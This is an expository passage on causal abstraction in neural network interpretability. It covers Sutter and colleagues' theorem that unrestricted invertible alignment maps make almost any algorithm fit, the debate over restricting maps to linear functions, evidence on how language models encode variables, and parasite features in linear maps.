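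Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested explanations of the permutation networks in a way that depends less on what people find convincing. They turned each explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network and runs faster than checking every input. The better an explanation captures the network, the tighter the guarantee can be. Across 100 trained networks, the programs based on families of permutations never guaranteed an accuracy above zero. The programs based on the researchers' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and nothing for about half.

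When the team examined the failures, they found that many of those networks departed from their explanation in ways they had not noticed. A poor guarantee may also come from a clumsy translation of the explanation into a program, and the method requires a person to propose an explanation first. But it gave the team a reason to look for something they had left out, in networks that fitted both earlier descriptions.

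## Why an unrestricted map fits almost any algorithm

Testing more candidate algorithms helps only if the wrong ones can fail, which depends on the alignment map. The equality and price-range candidates that scored badly were tested with rotations, which are a fairly restricted kind of map. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map only has to be invertible, practically any algorithm that gives the right answers will pass.

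### The theorem and its five assumptions

If a network and an algorithm meet the theorem's five assumptions, there are invertible maps, one for each layer, under which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output after every interchange intervention. The IIA is then exactly 1, even with swaps in several layers at once.

| Assumption | What it contributes to the proof | Is it realistic? |
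|---|---|---|
| The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on | Leaves plenty of hidden states that no input produces | Yes for text and digital images, but not for inputs that can be any real numbers |
| No two inputs share a hidden state in any layer | Lets the map identify the input from any layer | Probably, for language models |
| From each layer, some hidden state leads to each output, without a tie | Gives the map somewhere to send each swap | Not guaranteed with a large vocabulary, but language models seem able to produce all their tokens |
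| The network is large enough to host the algorithm | Provides a coordinate for each variable, in the right order, and a spare one in every layer | Yes for small algorithms and current networks |
| The network solves the task | Makes runs without a swap come out right | Usually, since researchers seldom analyse a network that fails |

The assumption that no two inputs share a hidden state has some support, even though a layer of ReLU units can merge different vectors. Sutter and colleagues proved that an untrained transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely keeps all texts distinct in every layer, provided its random weights are real numbers with unlimited precision. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues for the broader claim in its title. It grants that single components of a transformer do merge vectors, but the assumption fails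 only if two different prompts end up with the same hidden state. In their small equality network, Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million random inputs with each of ten random seeds and found no two that shared a hidden state.

Even an unrestricted map can fail when a layer merges inputs. For example, it fails for the old circuit in the second hidden layer of the equality network with exchanged connections.

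The last assumption restricts "any algorithm" to algorithms that solve the same task as the network, and so give the same answer to every input. The theorem can't show, for example, that a network that adds is really sorting. But it puts almost no limit on what happens between input and output. Suppose a network solves the equality task for inputs of 0 and 1, and has a layer of at least three units that keeps the sixteen inputs distinct and can still lead to either answer. Then all 22,179 two-variable algorithms for that task fit this layer perfectly.

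### How the proof builds the map

Sutter and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing the map. For a layer that holds one intermediate variable, the construction has four steps.

1. They give each hidden state that some input produces a set of new coordinates, chosen so that any two of these states differ in every coordinate. Each coordinate is then a complete label for the input. This is possible because a line has uncountably many points and there are only countably many inputs to label.
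2. They assign one coordinate to the variable. Since the coordinate identifies the input, and the input determines the variable's value, a lookup table can translate the coordinate into the value.
3. A swap combines the source's label in the variable's coordinate with the base's label in all the others. If the source and the base are different inputs, no input produces this combination, so the map can turn it into any unused hidden state. The algorithm predicts some output y* for this swap, and they pick a hidden state from which the network outputs y*.
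4. They pair off all the remaining points so that the map is invertible everywhere.

Step 3 requires enough hidden states that produce each output. If the network outputs y* from one hidden state without a tie, it also outputs y* from every hidden state close enough to that one, because small changes in activations cause small changes in the output probabilities. So uncountably many hidden states produce y*, and the construction uses only countably many.

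For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the proof repeats these steps from the first layer to the last. The spare coordinate in each layer stores the information about the base input and any earlier swaps needed to compute the later variables. Later layers must also keep the mixed states distinct, or this information would be lost.

Labelling every input with its own number requires numbers with unlimited digits. A 32-bit number has only about four billion possible values, far fewer than there are prompts, so a computer can't carry out the construction exactly. The construction still works in practice, because four billion labels are enough for any test set a researcher is likely to use.

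### A map for four inputs

The two-unit network for logical "and" is small enough for us to construct such a map by hand. Its hidden state is the input rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs True if H1 + H2 is greater than 1.8. It never compares its two inputs with each other.

The candidate algorithm does compare X1 and X2. Its intermediate variable V is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm answers True if V and X1 are both 1. This is a roundabout way to compute "and", but it gives the right answer for all four input pairs.

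The map needs two new coordinates, u and v. We assign u to V, leave v unassigned, and then label the inputs 1 to 4 in both coordinates.

| Input | Hidden state | New coordinates (u, v) | Value of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | (3, 3) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | (4, 4) | 1 |

A swap takes u from the source and v from the base. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the result is (1, 3), which is not the label of any input. The algorithm predicts True, because V is 1 on the source and X1 is 1 on the base. The map must therefore send (1, 3) to a hidden state whose two numbers sum to more than 1.8, and (1, 3) itself works. Where the algorithm predicts False, we negate both numbers. For example, the base (1, 1) and the source (0, 1) give the coordinates (2, 4), which the map turns into the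 hidden state (−2, −4).

The next table shows the hidden state after each of the sixteen swaps, with the network's answer.

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) False | (−2, −1) False | (−3, −1) False | (−4, −1) False |
| (0, 1) | (−1, −2) False | (−0.34, 0.94) False | (−3, −2) False | (−4, −2) False |
| (1, 0) | (1, 3) True | (−2, −3) False | (0.94, 0.34) False | (4, 3) True |
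| (1, 1) | (1, 4) True | (−2, −4) False | (−3, −4) False | (0.60, 1.28) True |

Every answer matches the algorithm's prediction, so the IIA is 1. The best possible rotation gets 14 of the 16 right, and a network that always answered False would get 12. To complete the map, we would have to re-pair thirteen other points, but we could leave the rest of the plane as it is. The finished map has sudden jumps, but a smooth one would work too, because in two or more dimensions a smooth invertible map can carry any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size.

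The same recipe works for any other V. There are seven ways to split four inputs into two groups, and each split has sixteen possible rules for what the last step does when a swap changes V. That makes 112 algorithms for "and" with one yes-or-no variable, and each fits this network with an IIA of 1.

After the swap, the network only checks whether a sum is greater than 1.8. The map compares X1 with X2, and in effect contains a separate entry for each pair of inputs, so Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Building it requires complete knowledge of both the network and the algorithm, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work for new inputs.

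### Learned maps on the equality task

To see whether gradient descent finds such maps in practice, Sutter and colleagues reused the hierarchical equality task and the three candidate algorithms from 2023. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units, then trained maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

They compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, they built up a group of units for each variable one unit at a time, always adding the unit that reduced the loss most. The second kind was a rotation. For the nonlinear kind, they used a reversible network with ten layers. A reversible layer splits the vector into two halves, a and b, and changes each half by an amount that depends only on the other:

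a′ = a + F(b), then b′ = b + G(a′)

F and G can be any neural networks, so the map can be as nonlinear as those networks are. It is still easy to invert, because subtracting G(a′) from b′ gives b, and then subtracting F(b) from a′ gives a.

The identity map generally did worst. The two equality algorithms showed a drop after the first layer with rotations, but this drop disappeared with the nonlinear map, so a researcher using that map would find no difference between the layers.

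The results on untrained networks are a strong reason for caution about taking the nonlinear result as evidence that the third layer still holds both equalities in a curved form that a rotation misses. A network with random weights has not learned to compare anything, yet the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% on its first layer, where guessing gives 50%. Wider maps and larger blocks of coordinates both raised the score. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

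In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The task has six objects in three consecutive pairs, and a pair matches if its two objects are equal. The answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one other pair does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers True if either check succeeds. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the other two does, then answers True if both checks succeed.

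The team trained one network to carry the variables of the first of these algorithms in its second layer, and another to carry those of the second algorithm in the same layer. They tested both algorithms on each network. With the identity map and with rotations, the algorithm they had trained into a network fitted that layer perfectly, while the other algorithm reached only about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With the more powerful nonlinear map, this difference vanished almost completely, so the team could no longer use the fit to identify which algorithm they had trained into the network.

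### The candidate that still failed

"Identity of first object" is an exception. It stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues investigated whether this was because the network had discarded the objects' identities, but the check on 1.28 million inputs found that all the hidden states were still distinct.

They then tested the map on its own training examples. Its IIA was at most 55% when it was trained on all 1.28 million examples, but over 99% when it was trained on only 1,000. A map of this size can apparently memorise a thousand cases but not a million, so the team concluded that it lacked the capacity for the complicated function in the proof.

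The distances between hidden states support the same conclusion. Among pairs of inputs with the same values for both equalities, the nearest were about 0.085 apart at the input but only about 0.0003 apart by the third layer. The nearest pairs with different equality values were still about 0.015 apart at that layer, some 45 times as far. The network still encodes the objects' identities there, but in differences so small that a map has trouble using them.

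This also qualifies the 2023 result, in which Geiger's team looked for the first object's identity inside the subspace for left equality and did not find it. A rotation can miss information that survives only as tiny differences, though this doesn't show whether the network ever uses them.

Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, take this failure as a sign of how strange the maps in the theorem are. They stress that Sutter's team found it very difficult to identify the required interventions, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This is true of the identity candidate but not of the equality algorithms, for which the same kind of map reached nearly 100% in layers where rotations did poorly. How hard a map is to learn depends on the candidate, so researchers can't rely on training difficulty to rule out false ones.

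### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on a task called indirect object identification. The prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops where Kristi is giving something to somebody, so the correct continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other person's name. If a swap changes the variable in this example, the predicted answer becomes "Kristi".

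The models had 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two larger ones learned the task. The team swapped half of the coordinates in the middle layer. Nonlinear maps fit untrained models of every size almost perfectly, but the fully trained 31M and 70M models scored lower than their untrained versions. The team tentatively suggests that hidden states in small models come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes them harder for a map to separate.

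The 410M model began to manage the task at around step 3,000 of training, but a map with eight reversible layers had near-perfect IIA from the start. A map with four layers did almost as well, with a dip around step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only once the model had finished training, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy, although it was sometimes higher.

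A low score with a powerful map can still result from how the map was trained. For the untrained 31M model, the loss stopped improving between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly dropped. A researcher who stopped halfway through the run of about 7,800 steps would have reported a failure. In one of five other versions of the 410M model, which had learned the task, even the complex map never fitted well, and the team suspects it had not trained the map properly.

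In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When the team used separate sets of names for training and testing, the map for the untrained 410M model no longer worked. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still fitted perfectly and the rotation fairly well. The map for the untrained model had probably learned what to do with particular names. Testing on new names separated a model that can do the task from one that cannot, which the ordinary IIA had failed to do. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in such analyses, though this comparison covers one task and one model size.

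The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the results for untrained networks and for the two small Pythia models don't follow from it. They are separate evidence, and in one respect more worrying, because the map appears to supply an ability that the network doesn't have.

For example, if we raise the "and" network's threshold from 1.8 to 3, it outputs False for all four inputs and no longer computes "and". The map in the table still sends three of the mixed states to points whose sums are 4, 5 and 7, so the network outputs True there, as the algorithm predicts. The network now matches the algorithm on 15 of the 16 swaps. The exception is (1, 1) swapped with itself, which changes nothing, so the map has to return the original hidden state. In a large data set, the base and the source are hardly ever the same input, so this constraint has almost no effect on the IIA.

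### The nonlinear representation dilemma

A more expressive map can raise the IIA either by finding a variable that the network stores nonlinearly or by computing part of the algorithm itself, and the score does not distinguish the two. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma: researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but those who lift that restriction have "no principled way" to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

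Nobody trains a completely unrestricted map. Even a reversible network with ten layers of a given width is restricted, as the identity candidate showed. But whether a candidate passes can depend on the map's size, and researchers have no accepted rule for choosing that size. In the task with six objects, the algorithm that computes "middle pair" and "first pair or last pair" never fitted the second layer of an ordinarily trained network perfectly when the map had a single reversible layer, however wide that layer was. With ten layers, the fit was almost perfect.

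Researchers who compare models with human behaviour face a similar choice. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that a more flexible way of fitting models to people's responses improves the predictions but makes it harder to tell competing models apart. It suggests, among other things, choosing test items on which the models' responses differ most. That helps when the fitting method is moderately flexible, but it would not with the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which can reproduce whatever each algorithm predicts.

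### The earlier dispute about probes

Interpretability researchers have already had much of this argument about probes. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a variable, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's hidden states. If a simple probe fails, the hidden states may still encode the variable in a more complicated form. If a complex probe succeeds, it may have memorised the answers or computed them itself. Researchers disagreed about how complex a probe should be and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never resolved the question.

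Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a partial remedy, which was to control for how much a probe can memorise. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) have since applied that control to causal abstraction. For alignment maps, this kind of control shows how high a map could score without help from the network, but researchers still have to decide how far above the control a score must be to count as a real result.

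Pimentel and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the whole trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. The results for Pythia 410M, with rotations and then reversible networks of one, two, four and eight layers, already form such a curve. It is more informative than a single IIA because readers can see how much freedom a candidate algorithm needs before it fits, but they can't tell from the curve which point to believe.

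Voita and Titov (2020) used minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe along with its errors. This would penalise a map like the one for the "and" network, since its entries for individual swaps take up more space as the number of inputs grows. The result would still depend on the method chosen for describing a map. Burns and colleagues (2023) trained probes without labels. That idea is harder to apply to DAS, because DAS gets its labels from the algorithm it is supposed to test.

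If the alignment map is flexible enough, a predictable change in the output after an intervention doesn't prove that the network uses the information being tested. Researchers had hoped that interventions would overcome the limitations of probes, which can find information that the network never uses. But a probe only reads the hidden state, while an alignment map also determines the new hidden state that the intervention writes. The proof constructs a map that selects a hidden state that already leads to the required answer.

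### What kind of restriction

The theorem implies that a high IIA counts as evidence for an algorithm only if researchers restrict the map in some way. It gives no reason to prefer one restriction over another. The construction needs a map that can treat every hidden state separately. Researchers can prevent this by assigning variables to single units, or by allowing only rotations or only reversible networks that are small compared with the number of test cases. The theorem therefore neither refutes nor confirms findings from rotation maps, such as those on equality and on Alpaca. *Parasite Features* reports that even some linear maps produce false matches.

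Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear representation hypothesis because the scores of rotations followed the 410M model's accuracy more closely than the scores of nonlinear maps did. They admit they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument, and they advise researchers to decide case by case how to restrict the map. A researcher with good reason to think that a network encodes the relevant variables linearly may restrict the map to linear functions, but otherwise has to examine how the IIA changes with the map's complexity.

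## Deciding whether to restrict the map to linear functions

The definition of causal abstraction requires only that the map be invertible, so the limit to rotations in standard DAS is a restriction that researchers add. They need some restriction, because an unrestricted map fits almost any algorithm that solves the task, but it is less clear that linearity is the right one.

### The charge of convenience

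Linear maps are convenient. Transposing a rotation matrix gives its inverse, and there are no layers or widths to choose. Researchers who use a reversible network have to choose both, then judge whether they trained it for long enough. Linear maps also give usable results, since some candidate algorithms pass and others fail.

That last advantage is a poor argument for linearity, because almost any tight restriction would make some candidates fail. If a researcher required variables to occupy only odd-numbered units, for example, most candidates would score badly, but more because of that rule than because of anything in the network. A restriction is worth having only if networks store variables in the way it permits.

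Sutter and colleagues see no reason to expect in advance that networks store information linearly, since networks compute nonlinear functions. They also point out that it is circular to use causal abstraction to learn how networks encode information, because researchers must assume an answer before running the test. They lean towards linear encoding themselves, but admit that this is an intuition.

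### Why a network might store variables linearly

One argument for linearity is that if a variable lies along one direction, the next layer can recover it with a single weighted sum, whereas recovering a variable that lies along a curve takes more computation. Geiger and colleagues note in their paper on computational explanation that neuroscientists reason in a similar way. If a linear function can decode information from neural activity, other parts of the brain can probably decode it too.

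The extra work may be very small, though. Suppose two activations x and y are each +1 or −1, and the variable is whether they are equal. No weighted sum of x and y separates the two cases. But |x + y| − 1 is +1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ, and two ReLU units can compute |x + y| as max(0, x + y) + max(0, −x − y). The next layer can therefore read this variable easily, even though a rotation cannot isolate it. Linear storage is more likely because it is easy to read, but it isn't necessary.

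Scores during training are a second argument for linear maps. A good measure should be low while a model can't yet do the task, and in Pythia 410M, rotations, which are linear, met this standard better than large nonlinear maps did. But the rotations sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, which implies that a linear map can also supply some of the ability.

The third argument is that variables found with linear maps help predict when a model will make mistakes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks, including indirect object identification, the price-range task, factual questions and multiple-choice exam questions. For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that should not affect how the model solves it, such as by writing prices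 in lira, adding typos or translating the names. Accuracy fell in all ten altered settings, in the worst case from 98% to 71%.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, reuses the interchange intervention:

1. The researcher locates a variable with linear DAS on ordinary prompts.
2. The model runs on a new prompt, and the researcher copies the variable's coordinates from that run into several runs on prompts that the model answered correctly.
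3. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly on the new prompt, so the method predicts a correct answer.

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary price-range prompts, a probe on the last token scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. After a change of currency, the probe dropped to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation to 0.86. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

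This is good evidence that linear maps can find something the model relies on, but the team didn't try nonlinear maps, so it doesn't show that they would do worse. A high IIA also didn't guarantee good prediction. Some representations in earlier layers had strong effects on the output but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those representations easily whether or not it answers correctly.

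### Evidence on how networks encode variables

The clearest case of nonlinear encoding comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single hidden state. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences and found "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction stores the symbol and its order of magnitude stores the position.

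Suppose each position scales its symbol's vector by a tenth as much as the position before. If a and b are the vectors for A and B, the sequence A, B, A becomes 1·a + 0.1·b + 0.01·a = 1.01a + 0.1b. The first and third symbols lie on the same line, so no rotation can give them separate coordinates. To read the third symbol, one must first work out the larger terms and subtract them.

Whether researchers found a linear encoding in a network trained on games of Othello depended on which variable they looked for. Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the colour of the disc on each square and found a nonlinear representation. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later looked for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and found a linear one.

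Engels and colleagues (2025) found that some features in pretrained language models need more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this finding as evidence of nonlinear encoding, while Geiger and colleagues call such features multi-dimensional but linear.

Much of this disagreement is about whether "linear" means that a concept occupies one direction or a flat subspace. A circle lies in a plane, so it is linear only in the second sense. Only that sense matters for an alignment map, because a rotation can give the weekday two coordinates and swap both at once. A researcher who allowed only one coordinate might get a low score and wrongly blame linearity, when the block was too small.

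Geiger and colleagues write that nobody knows of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Geiger also co-wrote three papers from 2026 on curved representations that are relevant to this claim.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 into February, rather than moving around a circle of months. When the researchers copied the relevant coordinates from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model often output the sum and never output a month. Coordinates from questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to September.

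The team found the variables for this addition with ordinary linear DAS. Subspaces of at most 16 dimensions isolated the two inputs with an IIA above 95% just before the model adds them in layer 18. The model also represents months on a curve, in this case a circle, but it does not use the circle to add. At the position where the model adds, the team could not reliably find the circle until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

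In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved layouts in the same model for ages, temperatures and colours, among others. Moving a hidden state along them changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the layouts affect behaviour. But in their proposed mathematical model, each curve or surface lies inside its own low-dimensional flat subspace. If that is right, a rotation can capture a whole curve by giving the variable enough coordinates. However, the subspaces may need more dimensions in total than the layer has, in which case they can't all be at right angles to each other, as a rotation would require. A single task may involve only a few of them, though.

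*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of moving a hidden state from one value to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday. One follows a curve fitted through the average hidden state for each value, and the other follows a straight line. On average, the curved path kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to the model's normal ones. Along the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

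This is a much bigger problem for steering a model along straight lines than for linear DAS, because an interchange intervention copies a variable's coordinates from a real run. If the block contains the whole curve, the swap goes from one point on the curve to another without passing through the points in between. Wurgaft and colleagues also manipulated only quantities that appear in the output, and they leave intermediate variables for future work.

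So none of the three papers supplies the missing example. The carry in addition might be one, because rotations fail to locate it in Llama-3.1-8B even though the model adds almost perfectly. *Parasite Features* leaves open the possibility that the model encodes the carry nonlinearly. But the model may not use a carry at all. Feucht and colleagues found that it represents sums through periodic features, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which may let it add without carrying.

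The lack of a known example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the work on language models that Geiger and colleagues review assumes that a linear map will find the variable if it is there. A researcher who found the variable with a flexible nonlinear map would have trouble convincing anyone, since such maps also succeed on untrained networks.

### Two circuits with the same outputs

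Geiger and colleagues give an example in which whether an algorithm counts as present depends only on which maps are permitted. The first circuit is the one for hierarchical equality, with B1 for the left pair, B2 for the right pair and C for the output. The second circuit replaces B1 and B2 with D1 and D2. Like B1, D1 is 1 if the left pair matches. D2 depends on all four inputs and is the final answer, which C copies. The two circuits give the same output for every input.

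The second circuit has no variable for the right pair, but D1 and D2 together determine whether that pair matches. If the left pair matches, an answer of 1 means that the right pair matches too. If the left pair differs, an answer of 0 means that the right pair matches. In both cases the right pair matches exactly when D1 = D2, which gives a recoding from the second circuit to the first:

B1 = D1, and B2 = 1 if D1 = D2, otherwise 0

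If we write +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", checking whether two values are equal becomes multiplication, because 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) are both 1. The recoding is then B2 = D1 × D2, which can be inverted with D2 = B1 × B2, but it is not linear because it multiplies two variables.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, D1 and D2, and the network outputs "yes" if D2 is positive. The base input (1, 1, 0, 1) has the hidden state (1, −1), and the source input (0, 1, 0, 0) has the hidden state (−1, −1). If a researcher proposes the first circuit and swaps B1, the circuit predicts "yes" because both pairs now differ.

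| What the researcher does | Hidden state after the swap | Network's answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies D1 | (−1, −1) | No | Yes |
| Copies D2 | (1, −1) | No | Yes |
| Recodes, copies B1 and recodes back | (−1, 1) | Yes | Yes |

With one coordinate per variable, the product recoding gets all sixteen combinations of base and source hidden states right for either variable. The best invertible linear map gets twelve right (an IIA of 75%), and the best rotation gets ten (63%). Someone who permits only rotations will therefore report that the first circuit describes this layer poorly, while someone who permits products will report a perfect match.

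Swapping D1 by itself has no effect on the answer, even though D1 records perfectly whether the left pair matches. The network reads only D2 from this point on. To hold B1 at 1 in the first circuit, one replaces a single function. In the second circuit, one has to fix D1 at 1 and also replace the function for D2 with one that compares only A3 and A4. (The preprint describes this as setting B1 to 0, but the functions it lists are the ones for B1 = 1.)

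The low scores of rotations in the third layer of the trained equality network may mean that the layer has merged the two equalities into the answer, or that it still stores them nonlinearly. Both are true of a layer like the one in the example above, which holds the answer and the left equality. Together, those two encode the right equality nonlinearly.

The Othello case involves the same arithmetic. If the two colours are coded as +1 and −1, and the two players likewise, then "mine or theirs" is the disc's colour multiplied by the colour of the player to move. A researcher restricted to linear maps can find either the disc's colour or "mine or theirs" and miss the other, so the restriction makes the choice of candidate matter more.

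### The older dispute about running a program

Philosophers met this problem much earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program. On the simplest view, a system runs a program if its states can be paired with the program's states so that each step of the program matches a step of the system. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that this view makes the claim that a system runs a program trivial.

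Suppose a program alternates between states A and B. A rock's exact physical state is different at every moment, so we can call its states in the first and third minutes "A" and its states in the second and fourth minutes "B". By the simple definition, the rock has just run the program, and with other labels it would have run a different one. Searle said that, by this definition, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

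Chalmers (1996) answered that a physical system implementing a program must also match what the program would have done from other states, which labels for one stretch of the rock's history leave out. He also required the program's state to have several components. Each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. A rock with one label per minute does not meet these conditions.

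Causal abstraction has similar conditions built in. Interventions test what would have happened, and each variable has its own block of coordinates. But Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument, because it holds despite these conditions. An unrestricted map creates the coordinates that serve as the "separate parts". The proof labels hidden states much as one labels the moments of the rock, then adds suitable hidden states for the swaps.

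### Accepting the permissive definition

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that a system implements an algorithm whenever some invertible recoding makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the system, so they don't rule out unnatural maps once and for all. A researcher who has such a recoding can control the system completely in the algorithm's terms. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more anyone could require for one system on one fixed set of inputs.

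However, they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. We may be reluctant to say that the second circuit implements the first, which they attribute to our intuitions about good explanations. Tasks rarely have sharp boundaries, and researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour but want to know what it will do with new inputs or after further training.

Their example is a child who has learned hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails with the arrows, the original test did not measure the ability we thought it did.

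The two circuits can differ in the same way. Suppose a system misjudges an unfamiliar right-hand pair. In the first circuit, a wrong B2 gives a wrong answer whatever the left pair is. In the second, a single function computes the answer from all four inputs, so the answer could be wrong with some left pairs and right with others. The pattern of errors would show which circuit better describes the system, even though both fit it perfectly on familiar inputs.

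This position is attractive mainly because it turns a dispute about definitions into something researchers can measure. It does not establish that maps should be linear. Geiger and colleagues say only that prediction may partly motivate the focus on linear maps, and they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

The new inputs also have to differ enough from those used to fit the map, because nonlinear maps pass tests on ordinary held-out data even on untrained networks. The test with new names in Pythia was harder and did separate the trained model from the untrained one. But the nonlinear map still fitted the trained model better than the rotation did, so this result is no reason to prefer linear maps.

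### What to state about the choice

Researchers should name the exact family of maps they used, because "linear" is too vague. *Parasite Features* points out that researchers who rely on the linear representation hypothesis have used both rotations and less restricted invertible linear maps. In the two-circuit example, the results for these two families differ by twelve percentage points. Researchers should also report how many coordinates they gave each variable and which other numbers they tried. Feucht and colleagues usually got their best results with the largest number they allowed. If the map is a reversible network, researchers should report its depth and width, and the IIA of smaller versions.

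The researcher should also give a reason to expect this kind of encoding, such as earlier results on the same model, and decide before the test how to describe a failure. For example, a low score can support the claim that no rotation with up to eight coordinates located the variable, but not the claim that the network does not compute it.

Some results should lead the researcher to reconsider:

| Result | What it counts against |
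|---|---|
| A rotation fits an untrained network, or scores well above the trained network's own accuracy | The rotation, which may be supplying part of the ability |
| The score keeps rising as the variable gets more coordinates | The block size, and not yet linearity |
| A rotation works once the researcher names the variable differently | The candidate algorithm |
| A nonlinear map works only when it is very large, or fails on new kinds of input | The nonlinear map |
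| Rotations fail at any block size, while a small nonlinear map works on the trained network and on new kinds of input but not on an untrained network | The restriction to linear maps |

Before turning to a large reversible network, a researcher who expects a curved encoding can try a method suggested by Wurgaft and colleagues. They fit a curve or surface to the natural hidden states of the network being studied, then use positions on it as the coordinates to swap. The fitting doesn't use the candidate algorithm's predictions, so it is less likely to produce a match that the network doesn't support. So far they have needed to know in advance how the values are arranged, as with the days of the week.

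## Checking whether a high score reflects the network's own computation

Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the construction that makes almost any algorithm fit, but it still allows a simpler kind of false match. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, describes this problem. A parasite feature joins a direction that separates inputs to an unrelated direction that steers outputs. Swapping along the joined direction changes the answer as the candidate algorithm predicts, although the network never connects the two original directions.

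### A neuron that does nothing

The paper opens with a thought experiment about an English language model that continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Suppose one direction in the model's hidden state influences whether the verb is singular or plural. We copy the model and add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the copy gives the same output as the original on every text.

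Suppose someone proposes an algorithm that no competent model follows, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". An alignment map can still include a coordinate at 45 degrees to both the new neuron and the number direction. The neuron's value differs between the two inputs, so swapping this coordinate between them also shifts the activation along the number direction, which affects the verb.

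Nobody adds such neurons to real models. But real hidden states contain plenty of information that a given task doesn't use, such as the subject's gender when the model is choosing between "is" and "are".

### Reading along one direction and writing along another

Under any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the hidden state as follows:

new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w

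The swap measures the difference between source and base along a read direction r and adds that amount to the base along a write direction w. The map only has to satisfy r · w = 1, so r can measure gender while w also contains verb number.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, d for gender and s for verb number. The network outputs "are" if s is above 0.5 and "is" if s is below −0.5. All the subjects are singular, so the state (d, s) is (−1, −1) for a man and (1, −1) for a woman. We use the linear map u = d, v = s − d, and assign u to the variable. Because v is the difference between s and d, replacing d while keeping v fixed changes s by the same amount.

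| Base | Source | (u, v) after the swap | (d, s) after the swap | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | are | are |
| Woman | Man | (−1, −2) | (−1, −3) | is | is |
| Man | Another man | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | is | is |
| Woman | Another woman | (1, −2) | (1, −1) | is | are |

The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives three conditions under which a linear map of this kind exists:

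1. Steering: along one direction, every hidden state beyond a threshold δ_steer leads to one output, and every hidden state beyond −δ_steer leads to the other.
2. Discrimination: along another direction, the two classes of input lie on opposite sides of zero, each more than δ_disc away from it.
3. Separation: the two directions are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc).

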